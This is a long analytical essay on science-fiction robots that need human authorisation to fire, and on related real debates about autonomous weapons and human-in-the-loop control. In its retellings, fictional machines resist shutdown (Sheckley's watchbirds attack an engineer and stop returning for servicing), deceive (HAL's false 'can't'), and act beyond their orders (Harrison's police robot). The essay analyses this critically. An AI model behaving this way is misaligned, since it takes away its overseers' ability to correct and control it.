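# Fictional robots that will not fire without a human's permission

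## What these stories are about, and the terms they need

In some science fiction, an armed robot can patrol, find a target and take aim, but must wait for a person to authorise the shot. In some of these stories, the robot also hesitates or objects after it has received its orders. These robots are less famous than the ones that run amok, and they raise different questions, chiefly what stops them from firing and how much a person's approval means when it is given in a hurry.

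Suppose a robot sentry guards a fuel depot. At night a man climbs the fence with something long under his arm. The robot turns its gun on him, follows him across the yard and sends a picture to a sergeant at the far end of the site, with a request for permission to fire. She looks at the picture, but the object could be a rifle or a length of pipe. Until she answers, the robot keeps the man in its sights and does not fire.

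The sergeant is the robot's *operator*, the one whose permission it needs. In some stories the operator is itself a machine. The American military's rules on autonomous weapons dropped the word "human" before "operator" in 2023, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, though they still define an operator as a person. The restriction that keeps the gun from firing until the sergeant agrees is an *authorisation lock*. Suppose she agrees, but the robot still holds its fire because it has worked out that the man is a plumber. This is a *veto*, the machine's own decision not to fire despite an order or permission. If the sergeant then enters a command that makes it fire anyway, she has used an *override*, which cancels a veto or a restriction.

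In the debate about real weapons, "override" usually means that a person steps in to stop a machine from attacking. The Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduced, uses the word this way and covers weapons whose operators can override them. In fiction, the person is often overriding a machine's refusal to attack.

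Without the lock, the sentry becomes an *autonomous weapon*, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that what makes a weapon autonomous is what it does, although the term "killer robot" may suggest a mechanical soldier. The weapon need not be clever. People who define the term in nearly the same words can still disagree about which machines it covers. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) concludes that it arguably fits the Pentagon's definition. Yet Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban, stated that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

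*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon's functions into mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering, and a machine may perform only some of these by itself. The paper's example is the Samsung SGR-1, a real sentry gun that finds its targets with motion detectors but does not pull its own trigger. The sentry at the depot works in much the same way. Its lock is on triggering, and it does everything else by itself, which is why a robot with a lock can look almost independent.

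Science fiction also has a simpler relative of the lock, the "smart gun". TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling conventions, describes it as a gun that works only for someone who has the key or passes a biometric scan. A robot's lock needs a similar check, since the man in the yard must not be able to give the order himself, but it also requires a decision about the particular target, made by someone who could have said no.

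### Four machines that are easy to confuse

An armed machine that is not firing looks much the same whatever the reason. There are at least four possible reasons, and each applies to a different kind of machine.

One is the robot that may never harm a person. Isaac Asimov's robots are the standard example. The first of his Three Laws of Robotics, as TV Tropes quotes it, begins "A robot may not injure a human being", and the second makes robots obey orders only where obedience would not break the first. A robot like this at the depot would not harm the man even if the sergeant gave it permission.

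Another kind of robot may harm, but only with permission. In the film *WarGames* (1983), the computer in charge of America's nuclear missiles cannot launch them without a code, so it tries to find the code. It is not a walking robot, but the lock works in the same way. An authorisation lock can hold back a machine that is entirely willing to kill, as it does for much of the film.

Other robots refuse to fire on their own judgement, and may do so even after a human has given permission. The drone in Peter Watts's story "Malak", for example, tries to break off attacks when it expects too many civilian deaths. A commander who wants the shot has to overcome the machine's own assessment of the attack.

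The last kind is the remotely controlled machine, which decides nothing itself. Future War Stories (2016), a blog on military science fiction, puts the American MQ-9 Reaper drone in this class. A crew on the ground chooses the target and fires the missile. Asking whether such a machine has permission to fire makes little sense, because the people who would give permission also fire the weapon.

These machines differ in what they do when the sergeant says yes. Asimov's robot still does not fire, while the robot with a lock does. The robot with its own judgement may or may not fire, depending on how it judges the man and his pipe. If the sentry is only a remote-controlled gun, it does not fire until the sergeant presses the button herself.

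The test can be applied only to a scene, and a story may not provide one right away. Harry Harrison's *Arm of the Law*, a 1958 story about a police robot on Mars, mentions "Robot Restriction Laws" at the start. The name alone doesn't show whether the laws forbid robots to hurt anyone at all or only to hurt anyone without an order. A robot may also have more than one restriction. If the sentry has both a lock and a conscience, it can't fire without the sergeant's permission and may refuse to fire even with it.

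### In, on and out of the loop

In the debate about real weapons, *Losing Humanity* divided robotic weapons into three categories by how much a person is involved in their actions, and people still use its labels. The categories are easiest to follow when applied to the same attack.

With the sergeant *in the loop*, the night goes as it did before. The robot finds the man, aims, and asks her for permission to fire. It fires only if she says yes, so if she doesn't answer, it doesn't fire.

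With the sergeant *on the loop*, the robot finds the man, aims, and tells her that it is about to fire. She can stop it, and may do so if she is watching the screen and decides in time. If she has stepped away, the robot fires and kills him.

If the sergeant is *out of the loop*, she switches the robot on at dusk and does nothing more. The robot finds the man, aims and fires, and she hears about it in the morning.

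The robot has the same eyesight and the same gun in all three versions. The first two differ in what happens when the sergeant doesn't respond. With her in the loop, the robot holds its fire, whereas with her on the loop, it kills the man. This difference is both the strongest argument for a lock and the strongest objection to one, because a lock that protects a plumber from an inattentive sergeant protects a saboteur just as well. If the long object is a rocket launcher and the telephone line is down, the saboteur can burn the depot while the robot waits for an answer.

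The labels specify a person's role but not how much attention she pays. For supervised weapons, Human Rights Watch addressed this problem by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to matter. It also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal robots with a human override but warned that oversight would fail if the operator was "merely a rubber stamp". Similarly, a sergeant who approves every picture within a second of receiving it is still in the loop, but her involvement hardly makes the man in the yard safer.

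The three labels also do not correspond to the four machines. Human Rights Watch included remote-controlled drones among its robots, so the Reaper and the sentry with a lock both count as "in the loop". But the Reaper's crew look for the target themselves, while the sergeant has the narrower job of approving or rejecting a target the robot has already found. She may never learn what else was in the yard.

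The official American category is looser still. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, the Pentagon's equivalent of "in the loop" is the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a person has selected. So a single yes may cover a whole formation of tanks, whereas the sergeant's yes covers one man. Just Security describes a problem case in which a drone swarm is sent against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the approval still holds for each tank that the drones then hunt down separately. A story that depends on a permission therefore has to establish how many targets it covers and how long it lasts.

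The same machine can also move between the categories without any change to its parts. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. It also reports that, by the chief executive's account in 2023, an operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort each time the drone identifies a possible target, which puts the operator in the loop. The Altius is about as close as a real weapon comes to the robot of these stories, since it could apparently attack without permission but people have arranged for it to wait.

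According to Just Security, whether such a machine is an autonomous weapon depends partly on the choice to let it act alone, and a drone that has to wait for consent is not operating as one. A United Nations group of government experts has leaned towards a different test. Its chair said in September 2026, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session, that the group's working description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. Under that test, much depends on how the depot sentry's lock works. If the firing circuit stays physically open until a signal arrives from the hut, the sentry cannot attack by itself. But if the only obstacle is a setting that a technician could change in a minute, one could fairly argue that the sentry had the capability all along. Some writers build a plot on this weakness by having somebody change the setting.

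### Waiting, rebelling and refusing

Most readers will be more familiar with armed robots that turn on their makers than with ones that wait for permission to fire. *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes lethal robot malfunctions and uprisings as a recurrent theme of American science fiction and names *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* as familiar cases. According to TV Tropes, almost every robot story before about 1940 already followed a "Frankenstein model", in which a robot needed constant human instructions and went berserk without them.

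Human control matters in that older model too, but the permission stories differ in what happens when control fails. If someone cuts the telephone line to the hut, the Frankenstein robot goes on a rampage, while the sentry with a lock stands in the yard with its gun up until somebody mends the line. The blame also shifts, because a robot with a working lock shoots the wrong man only when somebody has told it to, whereas a rebelling robot does what nobody told it to do. The reader's attention therefore goes to the sergeant and to what she knew when she said yes.

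The two patterns can overlap, because locks can break. *WarGames* starts with a lock and becomes a story about an out-of-control machine as the computer gets closer to finding the code. But a robot that defeats its lock and a robot that waits for a bad order and obeys it have failed in opposite ways, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. A stronger lock would stop the rebel but would not protect the plumber from a careless sergeant.

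The word "refuses" can mean that a robot has decided not to act or that it is unable to. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* recalls a well-known refusal from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL, the ship's computer, has killed most of the crew, and when a surviving astronaut orders it to open the pod bay door, it replies, "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that." The "can't" is false, because HAL could open the door and has decided not to. If the sentry at the depot used the same words before the sergeant had answered, they would be true, because the circuit is blocked whatever the robot decides.

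"The robot refused to fire" may mean that a circuit blocked the shot or that the robot took a moral stand, and only the moral stand could be to the robot's credit. Nobody praises a car for failing to start without its key. The distinction is harder to keep in mind when the robot talks, because a scriptwriter can give a robot with a blocked circuit a sorrowful voice, and an audience will take it as a sign of conscience. A veto may also come down to a number in a program, such as a limit on expected civilian deaths. It is then debatable whether the robot has taken a moral stand or has merely been stopped by another lock that its designers placed deeper in the program.

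Nobody seems to know how common these stories are. The nearest thing to a count is Theme Ontology's *AI safeguards theme*, an entry in a database that tags stories by subject, but it covers a much broader subject. It includes *Westworld* (1973), because the park staff wrongly trust their safeguards, and two episodes of a 2012 television series in which a character disables a robot's "Asimov constraints" for the sake of a woman's romantic needs. Neither has much to do with permission to fire. The works discussed here are therefore a selection. They can show how writers have handled the need for permission and the person who can grant it, but not how often writers have used the idea or whether it is becoming more popular.

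## Early stories: from robots that may not harm to robots that need an order

During the 1940s and 1950s, some writers of robot stories moved from an absolute ban on harming people to a restriction that an order could lift. The stories below are the earliest clear examples found, not necessarily the first written, and their dates do not show a steady shift. In "Adam Link's Vengeance", published by the brothers Earl and Otto Binder in 1940, the robot hero thinks that a robot must never kill a human "of his own free will". That wording could allow a robot to kill on someone else's orders, which Isaac Asimov's better-known laws, introduced soon afterwards, rule out.

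SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* dates the First Law to a May 1941 story and the full set of three to March 1942. Asimov credited them to his editor, John W. Campbell. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as an exercise in engineering design and quotes Asimov as saying he had grown tired of plots in which robots destroy their creator. The SF Encyclopedia finds little evidence of such hostility in robot stories from around 1940, so TV Tropes probably exaggerates in putting almost every earlier robot into the "Frankenstein model".

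### Why no order can release an Asimov robot's weapon

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), an engineer called Powell recites the laws while sheltering from the sun on Mercury. The First forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the Second, a robot must obey orders from humans "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third requires it to protect itself as long as this breaks neither of the others.

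Asimov's Second Law, which requires robots to obey humans, gives way to the First, which forbids harming them, and the First has no exceptions. If the sergeant at the fuel depot ordered an Asimov robot to shoot the man on the fence, it would refuse, because the Second Law doesn't cover orders to harm a human. An order from a general or a password wouldn't change that.

The First Law also applies whatever the man has done. Clarke quotes a line from another of Asimov's stories, "A robot may not judge whether a human being deserves death", and concludes that the First Law stops people from using a robot as an accomplice to murder. It would equally stop them from using one to shoot a saboteur.

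*Runaround* explains how this ranking works inside the robot. Each law sets up a "potential" in its brain, something like a voltage, and the strongest potential determines what the robot does. Powell's partner Donovan has sent a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, but he gave the order casually, so its potential is weak. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law, which governs self-protection. The danger increases near the pool, and at a certain distance the two potentials balance. Speedy circles the pool there, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. Later Donovan sends it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

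Orders therefore vary in strength, and a strong one can outweigh a robot's self-protection but not the First Law. Powell breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly sunlight, so that the danger to him will bring Speedy to him. The clumsy old robot he has been riding responds first, and it keeps coming even though he orders it to stay away and to stop.

The old machine has something close to an authorisation lock, although it restricts movement rather than firing. The robot must not move without a human on its back, and it apologises to Powell for this. The lock releases as soon as a person is in danger. An Asimov robot at the depot would likewise step in without waiting for permission if the man on the fence aimed at the sergeant.

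The ban has exceptions, but the robot makes them itself by comparing harms. In Clarke's example, the robot nursemaid in Asimov's first robot story snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A robot that could never risk hurting anyone would be useless around such dangers. The nursemaid needs no one's authorisation to rescue the girl, and it could not knock her over for any other reason even if someone authorised it.

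Someone who wanted to use such a robot as a weapon would do better to tamper with its definitions. In Asimov's later novels, the planet Solaria has robots that recognise only people with a Solarian accent as human, so they can attack anyone else without breaking the First Law as they understand it. Clarke raises another possibility, in which a man orders a robot to hurt somebody and threatens to kill himself unless it obeys. The order alone still can't make the robot attack, but refusing would now allow a human to come to harm. Both methods get round the ban on harming humans, though nobody has the authority to lift it.

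To turn the First Law into a rule that lets a robot harm people only with permission, a writer has to add an exception. Terry Pratchett did so in the comic fantasy *Going Postal* (2004), which SF Encyclopedia quotes. When a con man protests that a golem, the book's equivalent of a robot, mustn't harm a human being, the golem adds, "Unless Ordered To Do So By Duly Constituted Authority". Under that exception, the sergeant's permission would be enough, provided that she was the right sort of authority.

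### Robby is told to shoot a man

In the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), a character gives a robot an order that Asimov's laws would forbid it to obey. Morbius, a scholar who lives on a distant planet, wants to show visiting officers how safe his robot servant, Robby, is. According to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Robbie the Robot* (2012), an analysis of the film's imaginary technology, Morbius, who built Robby, first has it fire Commander Adams's sidearm at a nearby tree. He then tells it to point the weapon at Adams, "aim right between the eyes and fire".

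Robby does not fire. The robot's motors click and whir, its dome glows pinkish red, and blue sparks jump across it. Morbius explains that Robby is caught in a "sub-electronic dilemma" between the order and its basic inhibitions against harming rational beings. When Morbius cancels the order, the sparks stop at once and the glow fades over a few seconds. Dirks describes the same command and breakdown in *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*. CalTex Theatre's *Forbidden Planet* (1959), an Australian radio adaptation, repeats the scene almost word for word.

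The demonstration is a good one because Morbius changes so little between the two orders. Robby has the same gun and the same master, who is also its maker, and has shown that it can fire by shooting a tree, but it will not shoot a man when ordered to. In the radio version, the ship's doctor asks whether such a tool might become a deadly weapon in the wrong hands, and Morbius answers that it would not, even if he were a mad scientist.

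Robby's inhibition is broader than the First Law in one respect, because it protects "rational beings", which presumably includes intelligent aliens as well as humans. It also works less smoothly when it conflicts with an order. In *Runaround*, the First Law overrides Powell's order, and the old robot ignores him without coming to harm. Robby can neither carry out his order nor set it aside, and Morbius says that the conflict would blow every circuit in the robot's body if he let it continue.

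Sci-fi Interfaces finds this design strange because it damages the robot when the person who gave the order is at fault. It compares Robby to an email server that shuts down because somebody tried to send a virus, and suggests that the robot should instead ignore the order and politely explain why. This is a fair engineering criticism, since anyone whose orders Robby accepted could destroy it by telling it to commit a murder and then walking away. On screen, though, a polite explanation might have looked like an opinion, and Morbius needs to convince armed men that the robot has no choice. Dirks captions the moment "Robby Refusing to Fire" but also describes the robot, more accurately, as powerless and helpless.

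Later in the film, an invisible monster created by Morbius's subconscious comes to his house to kill, and Morbius orders Robby to kill it first. Robby again does nothing. In the CalTex Theatre script, Adams explains that the robot knows the monster is Morbius's "other self". The ban on killing, which saved Adams at the beginning, now leaves Adams, Morbius and Morbius's daughter undefended. Morbius has to stop the monster himself, and the effort kills him.

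A year later the same robot, Robby, appeared in *The Invisible Boy* (1957). An evil supercomputer takes control of Robby and cancels its prohibition against harming humans, a possibility never raised in *Forbidden Planet*. Some of the old inhibition evidently survives, because Robby frees a boy whom the computer has ordered it to torture. The film does not yet have a full lock, since the computer disables the protection altogether and does not have to approve each act of violence.

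### A police robot with a gun in its head

Harrison's *Arm of the Law* (August 1958) comes closer to a robot that needs a human's permission to fire. The magazine introduced the story with the question of how a machine could be involved in law enforcement and violence, and much of the plot shows how one robot handles both.

The robot arrives in a crate at the police station in Nineport, a dying town on Mars. Its manufacturer wants a field test and has apparently chosen an unimportant police force for it. The narrator, a sergeant, names the robot Ned. It is six feet tall and navy blue, and seems to lack only a badge and a gun to look like a policeman. The sergeant gives it a broom. He puts the thick operating manual in his desk without reading it, so he doesn't learn that Ned has a large gun behind a plate in the middle of its face.

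For about a week Ned sweeps and files. Then a liquor store reports a robbery. The sergeant is willing to go, but his Chief, who is lazy, hungry and about to go home, won't watch the desk. Ned offers to take the report. The Chief asks sarcastically why it doesn't go and make one, if it knows so much. Ned asks whether the Chief wants it to make a report on the robbery, and the Chief says yes to get rid of it.

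Ned walks in on a robbery. Two men raise their guns, and Ned tells them they are under arrest and must drop the weapons. They fire, and the bullets chip its paint. Ned disarms one man, blocks the other's escape and handcuffs both, then bandages one man's ricochet wound. Clarke observes that robots under Asimov's First Law could defend themselves against people only if they were fast and dexterous enough to avoid using injurious force. Ned is fast and dexterous enough, so for most of the story Harrison does not have to decide what it would do if gentler methods failed.

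Back at the station, Ned assures the Chief that it has not violated the Robotic Restriction Laws. It says the laws are part of its control circuits and so work automatically, and that it did not injure the men but "merely restrained them".

Harrison never gives the wording of these laws. The best clue is Ned's account of the time before them, when robots could "make their own decisions about killing". Ned describes a self-contained battery of large anti-aircraft guns whose radar detected every aircraft in the area. If an aircraft failed to return the correct identifying signal, the battery tracked it, computed its course, set the fuses, loaded and aimed the guns, and fired. No person took part once the battery was running, so people were out of the loop, in the terms of the modern debate.

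The components in Harrison's story already existed. By the end of the Second World War, anti-aircraft gunners had radar to follow aircraft, mechanical and electrical computers to work out where to aim, and coded radio signals to identify friendly planes, but human crews still decided when to open fire. Ned's battery also makes that decision, and the history in which robots once did so routinely is fictional.

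Unlike the sentry at the depot, the battery fires when it gets no answer, so a friendly pilot with a broken transmitter would almost certainly be killed. Under its rule, nobody checks who is in the aircraft. A public that had lived with such guns might well have passed a law against them, though Ned does not say what prompted the Restriction Laws.

If those laws only stopped robots from deciding for themselves to kill, a robot could still kill when a human decided it should, and Ned would have an authorisation lock. This reading fits Ned's history and the line printed under the story's title, which also refers to a time when robots made their own decisions. But the story leaves the question open. Ned first defends itself by saying that it injured nobody, which would be a natural defence under a complete ban on injury too, and no one in the story ever orders it to shoot a person.

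### The handcuff argument

The sergeant objects that police work is a complex human job. Ned agrees, and claims only to combine many pieces of police equipment in one body. It says that a radar meter already passes judgement on speeding drivers, and that an alcohol detector can assess a drunk better than the officer who arrested him. A policeman who arrests a man also handcuffs him, Ned says. "But if you order me to do it, I have made no moral decision." Ned describes itself in that case as just a machine for attaching handcuffs.

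The argument separates the decision to arrest a man from the physical act of handcuffing him. If the sergeant makes the decision, Ned only puts on the handcuffs, and the responsibility stays with the sergeant. Philosophers dispute whether a machine that follows rules could make a moral decision at all, but Ned does not need to settle that question, because it claims that someone else has already made the decision.

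The same reasoning would apply if Ned used a gun instead of handcuffs. Ned would be a machine for firing bullets, and the sergeant would still make the moral decision. This is the reasoning behind an authorisation lock. Ned states it clearly in 1958 but does not apply it to killing. Its example is an easy one, because the sergeant can take the handcuffs off if he has picked the wrong man.

The argument also needs somebody to have given the order. At the liquor store, the Chief asked for a report, but Ned decided on the arrest, and the sergeant made it official only after both men were in handcuffs. Ned acted before it had human approval, which is the reverse of what it goes on to describe. This is true even if one could defend Ned by saying that any police officer would have arrested men who drew guns during a robbery.

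Ned's next arrest is harder to excuse. A gangster called Alex walks into the station with a message from China Joe, the crime boss who runs the town and pays the police. Before anyone notices it move, Ned has announced a "Robot Arrest" under a numbered article of the statutes. It takes a bullet in the chest, removes Alex's gun and handcuffs him. The two human officers present would have forbidden the arrest if asked, since they expect it to get them killed.

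Police in several cities want Alex on charges that include attempted murder, and Ned could best defend the arrest on those grounds. A warrant is a kind of standing order from people who have already made the decision, and Ned would only be matching a face to a record, as the radar meter matches a speed to a limit. This reasonably explains how Ned knows whom to arrest, but not why it chooses to arrest him at that moment, in that room, when Alex's employer is certain to retaliate. China Joe's men soon arrive with a rocket launcher, and by the end of the fight the Chief and one of the gangsters are dead. Robert Sheckley had already written about police machines that act without asking in "Watchbird" (1953), but Ned is odder because it also has a theory that it only obeys.

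Ned fires its gun only once, and it has an order of sorts. The sergeant has driven with Ned to China Joe's bar to arrest Joe, whose car speeds out of an alley and past them. "Stop them!" the sergeant shouts, mostly to himself, as he fumbles with the gears. Ned leans its head out of the window, the plate in its face swivels open, and it puts one shell through each rear tyre.

Ned opens fire because the sergeant's shout, as the sergeant observes, "had been phrased as an order". The sergeant had not meant it for Ned. He did not mention a weapon, and until that moment he did not know there was one. The car was doing sixty with three men inside, who could easily have died in a crash, although it rolled to a stop. An order with so little detail leaves most of the decision to the robot, which has to choose the method and judge the risk to the passengers. When the Chief's sarcasm earlier sounded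 like an instruction to write a report, Ned asked him what he meant, but it does not ask the sergeant anything before it fires.

Harrison does not present any of this as a warning, since the unordered arrests bring down the gang and turn Nineport into an honest town. A person still makes the most serious decision, as the sergeant promises to arrange China Joe's return to Earth, where an electric chair is waiting for him. But the division of labour Ned described does not last. During the trouble the sergeant sarcastically pins a spare badge on Ned, which is immune to sarcasm and promises to fulfil all the obligations of the office. By the end Ned patrols the streets alone at night as a full police officer, although it had earlier said that replacing a human policeman was not its function.

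The sergeant, now Chief, is looking for a job elsewhere and says people will be surprised by who replaces him. He evidently means Ned, and as Chief of Police the robot would give the orders about handcuffs.

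## Police robots, stun weapons and levels of force

Ned made its arrests with handcuffs and fired its gun only at tyres. Police machines in fiction often have milder weapons too, so a writer can set a separate rule for each weapon. The obvious rule is to let the machine stun people on its own but require a person's permission to kill. This is one form of *graded force*, a design that sets different conditions for stunning and killing.

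Suppose the sentry robot at the fuel depot has a stun gun as well as a rifle, and needs the sergeant's permission only to fire the rifle. When the man comes over the fence with the long object, the robot stuns him at once, and he lies in the yard until the sergeant walks over and finds a length of pipe. This arrangement seems to remove the main drawback of an authorisation lock, because the robot can still defend the depot when the telephone line is broken. It assumes that a mistaken stun does so little harm that people can leave the decision to a machine.

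The three works below all involve stun weapons, though none of them divides the decisions in quite this way.

### Machines that shock without asking

In Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), the American government sends thousands of small flying machines over its cities to prevent murders. Most murderers in the story give off an unusual brain wave and certain glandular secretions just before they attack. A watchbird detects these, dives, and knocks the attacker down with an electric shock. No human operates or monitors it.

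At first the machines work well. One stuns a panicking thief as he is about to shoot a grocer. But some murderers don't give off the signs, so watchbirds that relied on those signs alone would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. The manufacturers therefore add learning circuits, which let the machines look for other acts that fit a general definition of murder and share what they learn. Part of the definition is "stopping the functions of a living organism by a living organism", with no mention of human beings or the law.

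With the learning circuits, the watchbirds catch a hired killer named Greco, who feels nothing about his work and so gives off no signs. They also stun a slaughterhouse worker, a warden about to carry out an execution and a farmer whipping his horse. All these acts fit the definition. Macintyre, the chief engineer at one of the manufacturers, says that they should have qualified the conditions. His employer, Gelsen, replies that they would have to know what murder is, and that if they knew, they wouldn't need the watchbirds.

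Soon the machines conclude that they are living organisms themselves. They attack an engineer who tries to switch one off, and they stop coming back for the weekly service at which he could have done it. One drives a surgeon away from the operating table, and the patient dies. Later they protect cars from drivers who want to turn off the engine, and the Earth from farmers who want to plough it. (By the same definition, a watchbird that counts itself as alive commits murder whenever it kills someone, but Sheckley doesn't pursue this.)

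Sheckley's watchbirds use graded force. They start with shocks, and their instructions allow them to kill a murderer "if all other means failed". *The Law-Giving Machines* (2013), a blog essay that compares the story with Larry Niven's "Cloak of Anarchy", is therefore inaccurate when it describes them as intended to kill murderers. But the machine itself judges whether the other means have failed. Greco keeps aiming at his victim after a watchbird has knocked him down twice, and the third shock kills him, a decision many people would accept from a police officer.

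The same instruction later causes a disaster, because the watchbirds also apply it to murder in general. Suppose a town has ten attempted murders a week and the machines stop nine of them. Once swatting a fly counts as murder, there may be ten thousand attempts a week, and the machines can reach only a few hundred. By their count, murder has soared and shocks have failed to prevent it, although nobody has become more violent. The watchbirds in the story reason this way and begin to shock to kill.

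A person who had to approve each shock would surely have spared the surgeon. If only killings needed approval, a person could have prevented those, but the machines would still have closed the operating theatres and the farms. The manufacturers try neither safeguard and instead build bigger machines, called Hawks, to hunt the watchbirds. They leave the Hawks without human control too, because remote control would be too slow. At the end of the story, a Hawk discovers other kinds of living organism to kill.

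### Who fires the copseyes

"Cloak of Anarchy" (1972), collected in Niven's *Tales of Known Space*, has a much milder police machine. It is set in King's Free Park, a stretch of disused Los Angeles freeway covered in grass and trees, where the law forbids only violence. Gold "copseyes" the size of basketballs float twelve feet above the visitors. Each has a television camera, a sonic stunner and a link to police headquarters. When one person attacks another, a copseye stuns them both, and they wake up separately. The copseyes have no lethal setting, so the only decision is when to stun.

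Niven never says outright who decides when a copseye fires. Police officers can steer the machines. When the narrator sees a copseye narrowly dodging rocks, he assumes that "Some cop was baiting them". But he also says that at night, when few visitors remain, the copseyes find their way by infrared and most of them "are not manned". Most likely, a copseye can stun people by itself and an officer can take over when he wants to. In that case the police are on the loop at best, and out of the loop for most copseyes at night. But an unmanned copseye may only keep watch and call an officer when somebody has to fire.

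The park's rule would suit an automatic machine, because a copseye that stuns both people has to recognise a fight but doesn't have to work out who started it. *Experimental drone uses AI to spot violence in crowds* (Fingas, 2018) describes a real drone system that flagged punching, kicking, stabbing and shooting for human attention. It was right 94 per cent of the time at best, but only 79 per cent with ten people in view, even though the volunteers in the test stood well apart and made dramatic movements. These 2018 figures are a poor guide to what software can do now, but they show why a crowded park would be a hard place to start using such a machine.

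The visitors have learned to use the stunners against each other. A woman whose admirer won't take no for an answer slaps him, a copseye stuns them both, and she walks away when she wakes up. Breaking a drinking fountain is not against the park's law, but the narrator and many other visitors punch people they catch doing it, so that a copseye will stun the vandal. A vandal who keeps losing part of his holiday this way will eventually give up.

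Then an artist named Ron Cole, who thinks anarchy might work, knocks out every copseye in the park with a device disguised as a pocket watch. A woman slaps a man who is bothering her, and neither of them is stunned. The man and his friend chase her. By midnight five young men have seized the fountain and won't let anyone drink, and a thirsty crowd has begun to beat them, one man using a rock. The violence ends only when working copseyes return and stun people.

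*SF Stories I'm Reading* (Steve, 2019), a review on a crime-fiction blog, takes the theme to be that anarchy isn't stable, which is also Cole's conclusion. *The Law-Giving Machines* suggests that the copseyes may have caused the trouble, since people who can't hurt each other have no reason to learn restraint. The narrator's behaviour gives this some support. He watches the gang beat a man at the fountain without stepping in, partly because he finds it hard to believe that no copseye is about to stun them all. One night in one park can't settle the question, but it suggests that automatic force can do harm even when the machine makes no mistakes.

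### A gun that needs a network's permission

The Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*, which began in 2012, reverses the usual roles, so that a human needs a machine's permission to fire. A detective holds a gun called a Dominator, and a computer network called the Sibyl System determines whether it will fire. Mediamatic, a Dutch arts organisation, describes this as a legal procedure reduced to a decision by the guns, in which Sibyl chooses whom to paralyse and whom to eliminate and a human officer pulls the trigger.

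When an officer points a Dominator at someone, it reports a number called the crime coefficient, which the network works out from the person's stress level and other biological readings. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Crime Coefficient*, a page in a fan encyclopedia, gives the thresholds. If the number is under 100, the trigger locks. From 100 to 299, the gun can only stun. Over 300 (the page doesn't cover exactly 300), it switches to a lethal setting by itself. The officer can't choose the setting, so she can't stun a person whose number is over 300.

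In the first episode, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki, police use the upper two levels on a suspect called Nobuo Okura. A street scanner has marked him as a likely criminal. He believes his life is over, so he takes a woman named Chika Shimazu hostage and abuses her. His coefficient has risen from 126.3 to 193.6 by the time a junior officer called Kagari takes aim, but it is still in the range for stunning. Kagari asks his superior, Ginoza, for permission to shoot and gets it, so both the network and a person have approved this shot. He fires, but Okura has taken stimulants and the stun has no effect. Okura escapes with his hostage. When another officer, Kogami, aims at him later, the reading is over 300, so the gun switches to its lethal setting and Kogami kills him.

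The hostage, Shimazu, then panics, and her coefficient climbs from 110 to 162.9 and then past 300. Kogami's gun changes to the lethal setting while he is pointing it at her. Akane Tsunemori, an inspector on her first day, tells him that Shimazu is a victim and stuns him to make sure he doesn't fire. Her gun works on him because officers of his rank have high coefficients themselves, and the police use them to hunt others like them. Her trigger would have locked if he had been an ordinary citizen with a reading under 100. Shimazu calms down, her coefficient drops, and Ginoza arrives and stuns her.

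Under this system, a person decides only whether to pull the trigger when the gun permits it. Tsunemori saves Shimazu's life by refusing to accept the gun's verdict, but she has to shoot a colleague to do it. The thresholds are less exact than they look because the number measures the target's state of mind, and a terrified hostage can score as high as her kidnapper.

The Dominator can also make the opposite mistake and fail to fire at a murderer. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass*, the villain, Makishima, is "criminally asymptomatic", meaning the network doesn't recognise him as a criminal. When Tsunemori points her Dominator at him as he murders her friend, it will not fire. Makishima is like Greco, the murderer whose calm hides him from the detectors. The watchbirds' makers dealt with such people by letting the machines extend their own definition of murder. The Dominator goes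 only by its number, so it doesn't start protecting flies, but it also can't respond to a murder that Tsunemori can see.

### Whether stunning needs less judgement

In Sheckley's story, a watchbird gives an old man "only a mild shock" when he tries to swat a fly with a newspaper, and his weak heart stops. A shock's effect depends partly on the person who receives it, and neither a robot nor an operator looking at a picture can usually see a heart condition. Even if the man on the depot fence is healthy, he might break his neck when he falls.

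Real stun weapons can also kill. Reuters reported in 2017 that it had found 1,005 deaths in the United States after police used Tasers on people, usually along with other force. In 153 of these, a coroner or medical examiner had named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. Police had used Tasers a great many times by then, so the risk in any one use was small. But if a robot needs permission to use a gun and not to stun people, it will sometimes kill someone without permission.

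There is still a good argument for a lower standard. Let *p* be the chance that the man is dangerous, *B* the harm that stopping a dangerous man would prevent, and *C* the harm done to him if he is innocent. If the sergeant wants to do the least harm overall, she should allow force when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 100 and killing an innocent man also counts as 100, she should be more than 50 per cent sure that the man is dangerous before she allows the rifle. If stunning him counts as 1, she needs to be only about 1 per cent sure.

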